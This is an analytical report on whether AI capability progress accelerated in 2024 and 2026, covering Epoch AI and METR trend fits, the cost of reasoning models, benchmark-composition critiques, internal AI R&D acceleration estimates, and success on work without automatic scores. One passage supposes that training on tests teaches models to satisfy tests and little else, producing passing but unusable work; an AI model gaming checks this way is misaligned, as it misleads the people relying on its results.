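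| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI didn't allow the last five curves to bend downwards, so only the split and the broken line could have shown a slowdown.

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict the later ones. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months.

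Epoch AI ran its analysis in four ways, because the result might depend on which models were included, and reached the same broad conclusions each time. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day, either held level between records or rising smoothly from one to the next.

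Progress since 2023 had sped up on three of the four measures. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted best across them, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several of the smooth curves predicted nearly as well. Epoch AI left out one model, or a tenth of the days, to see whether a different curve would then predict best. It often couldn't single out one accelerating curve, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its size or whether it was sudden.

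The reasoning split also benefited somewhat from hindsight. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had turned out to matter, but a forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to start a new line that September. Scoring by prediction guards against overfitting, but it can't remove the advantage of choosing the candidates in hindsight.

WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's unusual rules may be the reason. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused on this setting in training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect.

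### Training on answers a program can check

The main proposed cause is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check quickly. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write out an example solution. Mathematics and programming suit this method, and they also dominate the three measures that sped up. Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have accelerated as much.

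Developers also began using more computing power for each answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it replies, and every token costs money. Both changes came within a few months of each other, so a chart of scores against dates can't separate their effects. The difference matters for forecasts because if a developer keeps multiplying the cost of an answer, it will soon cost more than a person's work.

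### How much of the gain did developers buy?

Toby Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, calculated models' hourly costs from a METR chart of how their time horizons grow with spending per task. Ord divided the cost of a task at the model's horizon by the hours a person would need for it. On this measure, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same as a human software engineer, for two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord calls moderate evidence that unsustainable spending partly drives METR's trend.

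METR estimated the OpenAI models' prices from the price of o1, an older model, and Ord suspects the estimates are several times too high. The chart also covers few models. Its budgets are limits for each task, so a model may finish most tasks for much less and need the full amount only for the hardest. Dividing the limit by the horizon would then overstate the usual hourly cost.

Even so, Ord's figures suggest that spending alone can't explain the trend. GPT-5 needed about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. That is 24 times the money for 1.4 doublings of its horizon, or roughly nine times the money per doubling. Horizons have doubled about three times a year since 2024, which at that price would require a budget several hundred times larger each year. At the low-spending end of the curve, doubling the budget can more than double the horizon. But the horizon of every model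 in the chart eventually levelled off, so extra spending could not have given the older models the horizons of the newer ones. Better training was also necessary, even if much of its effect was to teach models to make good use of more tokens.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more because tasks are larger from spending more on tasks of the same size. If a model costs $5 to run on a task that would take a human one hour, and $20 on a four-hour task, the cost per hour of human work replaced is the same. Spending $20 on the one-hour task to raise the chance of success would increase that hourly cost. Redwood Research suspects that most of the progress in 2025 did not come from this second kind of spending, with some exceptions, such as the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

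In September 2025, METR's David Rein also doubted that cost was a serious limit. He said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that METR allowed about 8 million tokens per task, which for long tasks was at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert. That shows the models were affordable, but not how much of their improvement came from spending, because a model could still be cheap after its cost per hour of work had risen tenfold.

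### Did the tests change instead?

Lewis offers a rival explanation, that the benchmarks changed along with the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In the ECI's calculations, the new benchmarks have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, or about twice without Epoch AI's penalty on extreme values. If reasoning models are especially good at what the new benchmarks measure, the index will have started to favour these models just as they were released.

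A simplified example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose models gain three units a year in mathematics and coding and one unit a year in everything else. An index that gives mathematics and coding 20% of the weight rises by 1.4 units a year. If their weight grows to 80%, the index rises by 2.6 units a year, or 1.86 times as fast, even though progress has not sped up in either group of skills. That is almost equal to the ECI's acceleration, but it requires a very large shift in weight and a threefold difference in growth. A smaller shift would explain only part of the acceleration.

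Lewis thinks the other measures fit this account too. WeirdML shows no bend, and it is a single test with low discrimination, so its makeup can't have shifted. The mathematics index contains only one benchmark from before 2024, whose discrimination is 30% to 40% lower than that of the rest, and the index's bend looks smaller than the ECI's. On METR's tasks, scores start to climb faster at about 25%, roughly where the very short tasks run out.

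The timing is a problem for the last point. In the METR data that Epoch AI published with its first analysis, GPT-4 already averaged 36% in March 2023. Its successors and Claude 3 Opus stayed between 35% and 40% until April 2024, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 48% in June and o1 reached 56% in December. These scores come from METR's original tasks and Lewis used the revised ones, so the percentages may not match exactly. But the standstill and the rapid rise that followed were both well above 25%, so a join at that level doesn't explain them.

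The choice of tasks can still change the measured growth rate by an amount similar to the 40% speed-up that Epoch AI found in 2024. METR's January 2026 revision raised the measured growth rate since 2023 by 26%, mostly because it changed the tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but this is a less likely cause of the apparent speed-up. The best models crossed that range between 2023 and late 2024, yet METR's published horizons still closely match Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability. However, their statistical model can't test Lewis's explanation, because it assumes that short and long tasks distinguish stronger from weaker models equally well.

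Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. The 2024 cut-off is arbitrary, and some benchmark dates came from web searches. The pattern would also appear if the new tests really had higher discrimination and the index had corrected for this properly. Most models with scores are also recent, so very easy and very hard tests may seem to have low discrimination only because nearly all their scores are close to 0% or 100%.

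### The forecast of a plateau

Ge and colleagues accept that reasoning brought a burst of progress, but argued in February 2026 that it would soon fade. Claude Opus 4.6 soon passed the ceiling of their simple S-curve. Their more elaborate model treats reasoning as a second technology that multiplies the ability of the base model:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the release date, and *b* and *r* are S-curves for basic ability and reasoning. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The fitted curve for basic ability is steepest in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning is steepest in June 2026. On this account, reasoning became the main source of progress just as gains from the older way of improving models were diminishing.

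Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of S-curves grows exponentially at first and then more slowly as each one levels off. On a logarithmic scale, growth in such a model can only slow down unless a new technology arrives, so a speed-up like the one in 2024 requires one. They say that data alone can't predict the next breakthrough.

This model stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens, but the predicted plateau didn't arrive on time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 162 minutes in November 2025, and extending that with a seven-month doubling time gives about five and a half hours for early July 2026. If the reasoning curve was halfway up at that point, the ceiling would be around 11 hours, or somewhat more if basic ability was still growing. By November 2026, however, the best models had reached about a working week, according to Faisal's account of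 the estimates by Kinniment and colleagues. The new tasks differ from those that Ge and colleagues used, but METR's previous change of tasks lengthened GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, whereas a working week is more than three times the predicted ceiling.

### Four curves that fit equally well

The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the more modest claim that four shapes for the trend in ability fit METR's revised data about equally well but give very different forecasts for the 50% horizon. It reanalyses the data with a Bayesian model that jointly estimates the difficulty of each task, the ability of each AI model and the trend in ability over time. Unlike METR's model, it allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

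| Trend in ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
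| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

A straight line here means exponential growth in hours, with a doubling time of 4.3 months. The post also fitted a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data did not constrain that date. The post's intervals are probably too narrow because they don't account for uncertainty in the human times.

These results don't count against a speed-up in 2024, because the main analysis starts at about the time of the bend and tests whether progress kept accelerating afterwards. Adding METR's older models produced a kink that no single smooth trend fit well. The post did not fit a broken line, which would have tested the 2024 bend directly, partly because each statistical model took so long to run.

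Later results fit the straight line well and count against an early plateau. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, a doubling time of 4.3 months predicts a horizon of about 37 hours a year later, close to the working week that METR reported. The later results don't rule out the curves that bend upwards, because those curves make similar predictions over so short a period.

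The post also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because unusually hard tasks reduce a model's average success by more than unusually easy ones raise it. METR staff replied that their curve already captures most of this effect, and the post's author conceded that part of the criticism was wrong. Either way, an error by a constant factor couldn't create a bend in the trend.

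### Which explanation fits best?

Progress in mathematics and software probably sped up in 2024, though by an uncertain amount. One reason to think so is that the faster trend was visible before most of the models that later confirmed it were released. Rein recalls that METR's first version of the chart, from December 2024, used only that year's models and gave a doubling time of four months. METR then added older models, and the combined trend had a doubling time of seven months. Rein calls fitting broken lines to 10 or 15 points "pretty sketchy", but found that the four-month trend had predicted the 2025 models much better than the seven-month trend. Cotra calculated that the slower trend would lead to a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, about half of what METR now reports.

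The continued fast growth makes a brief burst unlikely, but it doesn't rule out Lewis's explanation. If longer tasks exaggerate progress, they will keep doing so as long as models are working through them. To separate a real speed-up from a change in the tests, researchers could calculate the trend from METR's longer tasks alone. If the trend still bent in 2024, combining them with the short tasks would not be the cause. Researchers could also recalculate the ECI using only benchmarks from before 2024, which Lewis did not try. If the newer tests caused the bend, it should disappear, although many of the older ones are now too easy to distinguish the best models.

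Testing the role of spending requires different data. If researchers compared models from 2023 to 2026 at the same cost per hour of human work, any remaining speed-up would come from better models and cheaper computing. Holding the number of tokens per task fixed would also remove the effect of falling prices. Running the same reasoning models with reasoning switched off would then show how much they had improved at answering directly.

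## Did progress speed up again in 2026?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and reported that the new model scored well above the company's earlier trend. It used AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which includes both internal and public benchmarks. Until then, Anthropic's models had gained about 15.5 points a year, close to the pace Epoch AI found for frontier models overall after progress sped up in 2024. The size of the new speed-up depended on which model Anthropic chose as the start of the faster trend.

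| Start of the faster trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3-fold |

Moving the start date by less than three months more than doubles the estimate. Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether later models would continue the faster trend. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research because the staff involved said AI had given them little help. It kept the details secret.

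### What one strong release does to a trend

Suppose that a company releases a model every two months and that its scores rise steadily by 15 points a year, except that the latest model scores 5 points above the trend. A line fitted by least squares through the last *n* releases then becomes steeper by

6e / (n(n + 1)h)

where *e* is the number of points by which the latest model exceeds the trend and *h* is the time between releases, here a sixth of a year.

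| Releases in the fit | Period covered | Fitted points a year | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months | 30 | 2.0-fold |
| 4 | 6 months | 24 | 1.6-fold |
| 6 | 10 months | 19.3 | 1.3-fold |
| 12 | 22 months | 16.2 | 1.1-fold |

When a trend is fitted to only three releases, one strong model can double the fitted pace from 15 to 30 points a year. If a fourth model then falls back onto the old trend, the fitted pace drops to 18 points a year.

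Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was on the old trend. But Anthropic announced it only nine days after Mythos Preview, and it belonged to a cheaper class of model, so it is weak evidence of how fast the company's best models were improving.

In spring 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests it was about five times larger, and a developer can't make an increase that large every two months.

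Outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public index. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that these estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores, so they are not independent evidence against a speed-up. The same result was far above the trend line for Anthropic's models but close to the trend line for all developers' models.

Both can be true if Anthropic was catching up. Suppose the frontier rises by 15 points a year, and a company that starts 5 points behind catches up in six months. Its models gain 12.5 points in that time, a rate of 25 points a year, even though the frontier hasn't sped up.

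AI could also have made Anthropic's researchers faster. In an informal poll with 130 responses, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive as they would be without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful as having every employee think, write and hold meetings at four times the normal speed, which Redwood Research considered very unlikely. Mythos Preview also could not have sped up the work that produced it. Its predecessors did, but Todd judged their help too small to explain the jump.

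### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Much better evidence came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR to study its internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers, who interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

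METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period began around the time of the 2024 bend, so its pace was already fast.

| Estimate | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices in the analysis | 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold |
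| Models from all developers | 1.4-fold |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2-fold (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone is the better estimate.

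The case for a lasting speed-up depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, which would bring future scores forward by a few months but leave the pace of progress unchanged. According to Mowshowitz, the newer internal models don't fit this account, and adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

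But unreleased models can also distort a trend if they appear only at its end. Companies have their newest models before the public does. Suppose the gap is three months, and an analyst dates older models by their release but the latest ones by when the company first had them. The last year of the series will then contain 15 months of progress, and steady growth will look 1.25 times as fast as it is. Dating all the models the same way avoids this.

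Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, as METR notes. This makes the newest scores the least certain, and those scores affect the slope most.

### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

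Readers can therefore examine the AECI trend, but METR's confidence is based largely on unpublished evidence. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but declined to provide the unredacted report. White wrote that the redacted information is commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, and acknowledged that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify.

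There are still reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and Mowshowitz reports that its team hadn't expected to find a substantial speed-up. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. However, Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. This gave the company a reason to welcome a finding of rapid progress, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also calling on the industry to slow down.

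Anthropic's safety policy defines acceleration as "dramatic" when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In April, Anthropic said it was "well short" of such a doubling. In its public risk report in August, it said AI had sped up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain assessment, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

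METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public statement in August was more definite than the evidence justified.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

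METR guesses that AI causes most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but says this figure is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

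Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The starting point is that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used to train it. Let *c* be the growth rate of compute and *s* the growth rate of efficiency, both on a logarithmic scale. The overall pace is *c* + *s*. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, doubling the overall pace requires efficiency to grow at

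2(c + s) − c = c + 2s

This is 2 + c/s times its old rate. Efficiency would now have to improve three times as fast if compute had been contributing as much as efficiency, or 2.5 times as fast if compute had been contributing half as much.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so making them faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in efficiency. To allow for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a speed-up in efficiency of two to three times, which requires a speed-up in labour of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate for labour to about ten times. Anthropic's staff report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to this estimate.

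That match is weaker support than it looks. Thomas Kwa of METR points to a study in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Kwa instead estimated AI's effect from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce. Output per person in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times what it was in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic formula gives an increase in their total output by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The true figure could be lower if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

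Kwa then uses a formula from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt for the overall pace of research:

speed-up = (speed-up in labour)^0.55 × (growth in research compute)^0.45

In Kwa's calculation, which holds research compute fixed, labour that is 2.8 times as productive makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research takes labour that is about 3.5 times as productive. Cotra's figure for a doubling is ten. The figures differ mostly because Cotra's is for doubling the growth of the models' capability, part of which comes from training compute that AI doesn't affect.

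The same formula gives a reason to doubt the 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. This is separate from the compute used to train the final model, which METR ruled out as a cause. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect. AI would then be directly responsible for about 44% (55% of METR's 80%), which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

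Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so it remains an assumption. If Anthropic did buy more compute because AI had made compute more useful, one could also count the effect of that compute as indirectly due to AI. Either way, the argument is about the cause of the speed-up, not its size.

The estimate surprised even forecasters who expected rapid progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November was less than 4% under the most aggressive of their models. They responded by moving their forecasts earlier. Such an unexpected result is also a good reason to want to see the underlying evidence, but only METR and Anthropic can see it.

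### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own work had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, as Mythos Preview had at Anthropic. Google DeepMind attributed Argon's score to more compute and organisational investment.

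At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two statements could both be true, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster. If improvements become harder to find each year, a company may need increasing help from AI just to keep its index rising at the old rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind than those in the October report. He gave no measured rate, so his remark is weaker evidence about the pace than the index is.

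The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic may be real, since one company can find a better training method or use AI more effectively than another. But the companies also use different internal indexes, with different benchmarks, and outsiders can't rescore both sets of models on one scale.

OpenAI published figures on how well AI does research tasks, which are only indirect evidence about the pace of progress. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day.

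Suppose a researcher's whole job consisted of tasks like these, and handing them over and checking the results took no time. With agents doing 46% of the work, the researcher would finish everything in 54% of the time, or about 1.9 times as fast. The same calculation for March gives 1.3. But checking takes time, and researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate might be lower on the rest of their work. The pace of progress also depends on compute for experiments, as in Kwa's formula. Two measurements can show that agents improved between March and October, but it would take at least a third measurement to show whether they were improving faster by the end.

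### Did the whole frontier speed up?

Epoch AI's index covers all the main developers and uses their released models, so it avoids some of the problems with internal data. When Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, Bogaart and colleagues noted that this was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. They used the trend from before GPT-6 Astra, so the two latest records couldn't raise the trend line. They also cautioned that the score was just one data point.

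The measured pace depends on the end date. In November 2025 the highest score was Gemini 3 Pro's 154. On 8 November 2026 it was GPT-6 Astra's 169, a gain of 15 points in about a year, the same pace Epoch AI had found since April 2024. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the next day, which raised the gain to 20 points, or 1.3 times the old pace.

Even this may be slightly too high, because the 2025 and 2026 scores come from different fits of the index. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by three points between two of Epoch AI's publications. If the new fit caused that rise but left the 2025 scores unchanged, the real gain was 17 points, or 1.1 times the old pace.

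These figures are below METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers and well below its estimate for Anthropic alone. The comparison is inexact because METR used Anthropic's index and included models unavailable to the public. METR's time horizons are also inconclusive, because the latest doubling time of about 3.6 months falls between METR's two estimates from January. The evidence for a new speed-up in 2026 is therefore fairly strong for Anthropic and much weaker for the frontier as a whole, where nearly all of it comes from one release.

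## Is progress as fast on work that has no automatic score?

Nearly all the trends described so far come from tasks that a program can mark, mostly in coding and mathematics. Programmers check code by running tests, and an answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong. But it may take years to find out whether a model has chosen a good research question. If models improve fastest where marking is easy, these trends overstate their general progress.

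### Why coding and mathematics dominate

Quick marking makes it cheap to run a benchmark on hundreds of models. It also makes a field easier to train on, because reinforcement learning requires marking a huge number of attempts. If an expert paid $60 an hour spent ten minutes judging each of a million attempts, the judging would cost $10 million, while a program could do it for very little. Fields that are quick to mark therefore supply most of the test scores and much of the training. Naam calls this a kind of selection bias, and the newsletter Understanding AI notes that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks. Easy marking doesn't guarantee faster progress, though, since WeirdML is also scored automatically and showed no speed-up in 2024.

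Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR listed several ways its original tasks differed from real work. The tasks had automatic scores and involved no other people or AI agents to work with or compete against. They rarely required careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely meant failing the task. Their environment stayed much the same unless the model changed it. METR rated its tasks on 16 such kinds of "messiness", and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result, but it only shows how good the models of early 2025 were at messy work, not how fast they were improving.

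### When people judge the whole result

A model can pass every test and still produce work that nobody wants to use. In follow-up work, METR found that models succeeded substantially less often when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scores. A test might check that a program gives the right output, but the people who maintain the program also need to be able to understand and change the code.

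Work that passes tests but isn't usable affects the trend only if its share of passing work changes. Suppose a model's test score rises from 40% to 80%. If half of the passing work remains usable, usable work also doubles, from 20% to 40%. But if training on tests teaches models to satisfy the tests and little else, the usable share of passing work might fall from a half to a third. Usable work would then rise only from 20% to about 27%.

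### METR's judgement tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In the other, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

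The first result is hard to turn into a success rate without knowing how many designs the researchers scored. If they had scored 20, a model that produced a useful design 14% of the time would still have a 5% chance of producing none. In the same report, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The bar may be lower than what METR's staff would call useful, or this rating and the first result may refer to different sets of models. Two verbal grades a year apart show improvement but can't show acceleration. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

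The philosophy task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Mythos 5.1. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes 951 critiques of positions in fields such as decision theory, ethics and AI safety. Experts rated each critique overall and on several qualities, including how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, and how much of it is irrelevant ("dead weight"). A model does well if its ratings are close to the experts' ratings.

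*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which used a version with 763 critiques, gives the scoring formula. For a critique that the human rater found reasonably clear, the model's error is

0.5·|Δoverall| + 0.2·|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1·|Δclarity| + 0.1·|Δcorrectness| + 0.05·|Δdead weight| + 0.05·|Δsingle issue|

where Δ is the difference between the model's rating and the human's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and "single issue" is how far the critique sticks to one point. If the model's overall rating is 0.2 too low and its rating for correctness is 0.3 too high, its error is 0.1 + 0.03, or 0.13. A model could keep its error fairly low by giving everything a middling score, without being able to tell good arguments from bad. The dataset therefore has a second measure, based on how the model ranks pairs of critiques of the same position.

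*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* also reports that reasoning before answering doesn't typically improve models' performance. Reasoning models account for much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, so this is evidence of a real difference between work that has an automatic score and work that doesn't. If reasoning adds little on philosophical arguments, the methods behind the 2024 speed-up may have helped less there.

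### Sixty thousand grades from workers

The broadest evidence comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started with the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation and had GPT-4 select those on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They collected up to two realistic examples of each of 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work estimated how long each task would take and graded the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. A grade of 7 means just good enough to use without edits, 8 means as good as an average worker's answer, and 9 means better than that.

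Across all the models, 60% of answers earned at least a 7 and 27% earned a 9. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models (the share of answers graded 7 or higher) rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues found that success hardly depended on the length of the task. With *t* as the human time in minutes, their fitted curve for all models together is

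ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀ t

The estimated slope on METR's original tasks was 1.08 instead of 0.27. The table shows what this difference means for a model that succeeds half the time at some starting task length.

| Task length | Success with METR's slope | Success with the workers' slope |
|---|---|---|
| Starting length | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times as long | 25% | 43% |
| 100 times as long | 10% | 37% |

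With a steep slope, a better model can quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a given length, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. With a flat slope, which they call a rising tide, success improves gradually on tasks of all lengths. They tested several explanations for the difference in slope between METR's tasks and the workers' tasks. Dropping METR's shortest tasks changed its slope only to 0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference, typically a factor of 5.5. They think the more likely reason is that METR's tasks tend to have one right answer, while many of the workers' tasks don't.

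At a fixed success rate, the length of task that models can do doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's trends. But this figure depends on the slope:

doubling time = log₁₀ 2 · β / δ

Here β is the slope and δ is the yearly rise in ln(p / (1 − p)). With METR's slope, the same yearly improvement would make the doubling time four times as long, at nearly 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

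Progress on work that has no automatic score seems slower than on METR's tasks. Lewis estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon adds about 6 points to a model's raw score. With a doubling every 89 days, that is about 25 points a year. The comparison is rough because a percentage point may not represent the same gain in ability on both sets of tasks, but it fits the idea that METR's trend overstates progress elsewhere.

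The workers' grades give less support to the idea that coding is special. Models succeeded on 56% of computer and mathematical tasks, below the average for all jobs. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, at 50%, and written tasks from installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69%. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families. But the models were limited to 700-word answers and couldn't open files or use software, so the test left out much of what makes recent coding agents useful.

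The study also left out much of what makes ordinary jobs difficult. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and nobody used the answers in a real business. The study can't show whether progress sped up in 2024, because its trend begins around then and assumes a constant rate. Estimates for single quarters were consistent with that rate. If it continued, models would produce usable answers 88% to 97% of the time on most of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because they doubt that computing power can keep growing as fast.

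Larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks, while newer models improved on older ones about equally at all task lengths. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine the steps, which size alone doesn't provide.

### Freelance projects and legal work

Results on complete projects look much worse. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), which announced the worker study in April, mentions findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. A freelance client pays for a finished product, which may have many parts, so steady gains on the parts could look like a sudden surge on whole projects, as with all-or-nothing scoring. If a project has ten parts and failures are independent, a model that does each part acceptably 70% of the time will complete only 3% of projects, and one that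 does so 90% of the time will complete 35%.

The time a freelance job takes isn't always a good guide to how hard it is for a model. METR points to SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. Higher-paid jobs should usually take longer, and METR couldn't explain the result. If longer jobs are no harder for models, a time horizon for this work would mean little.

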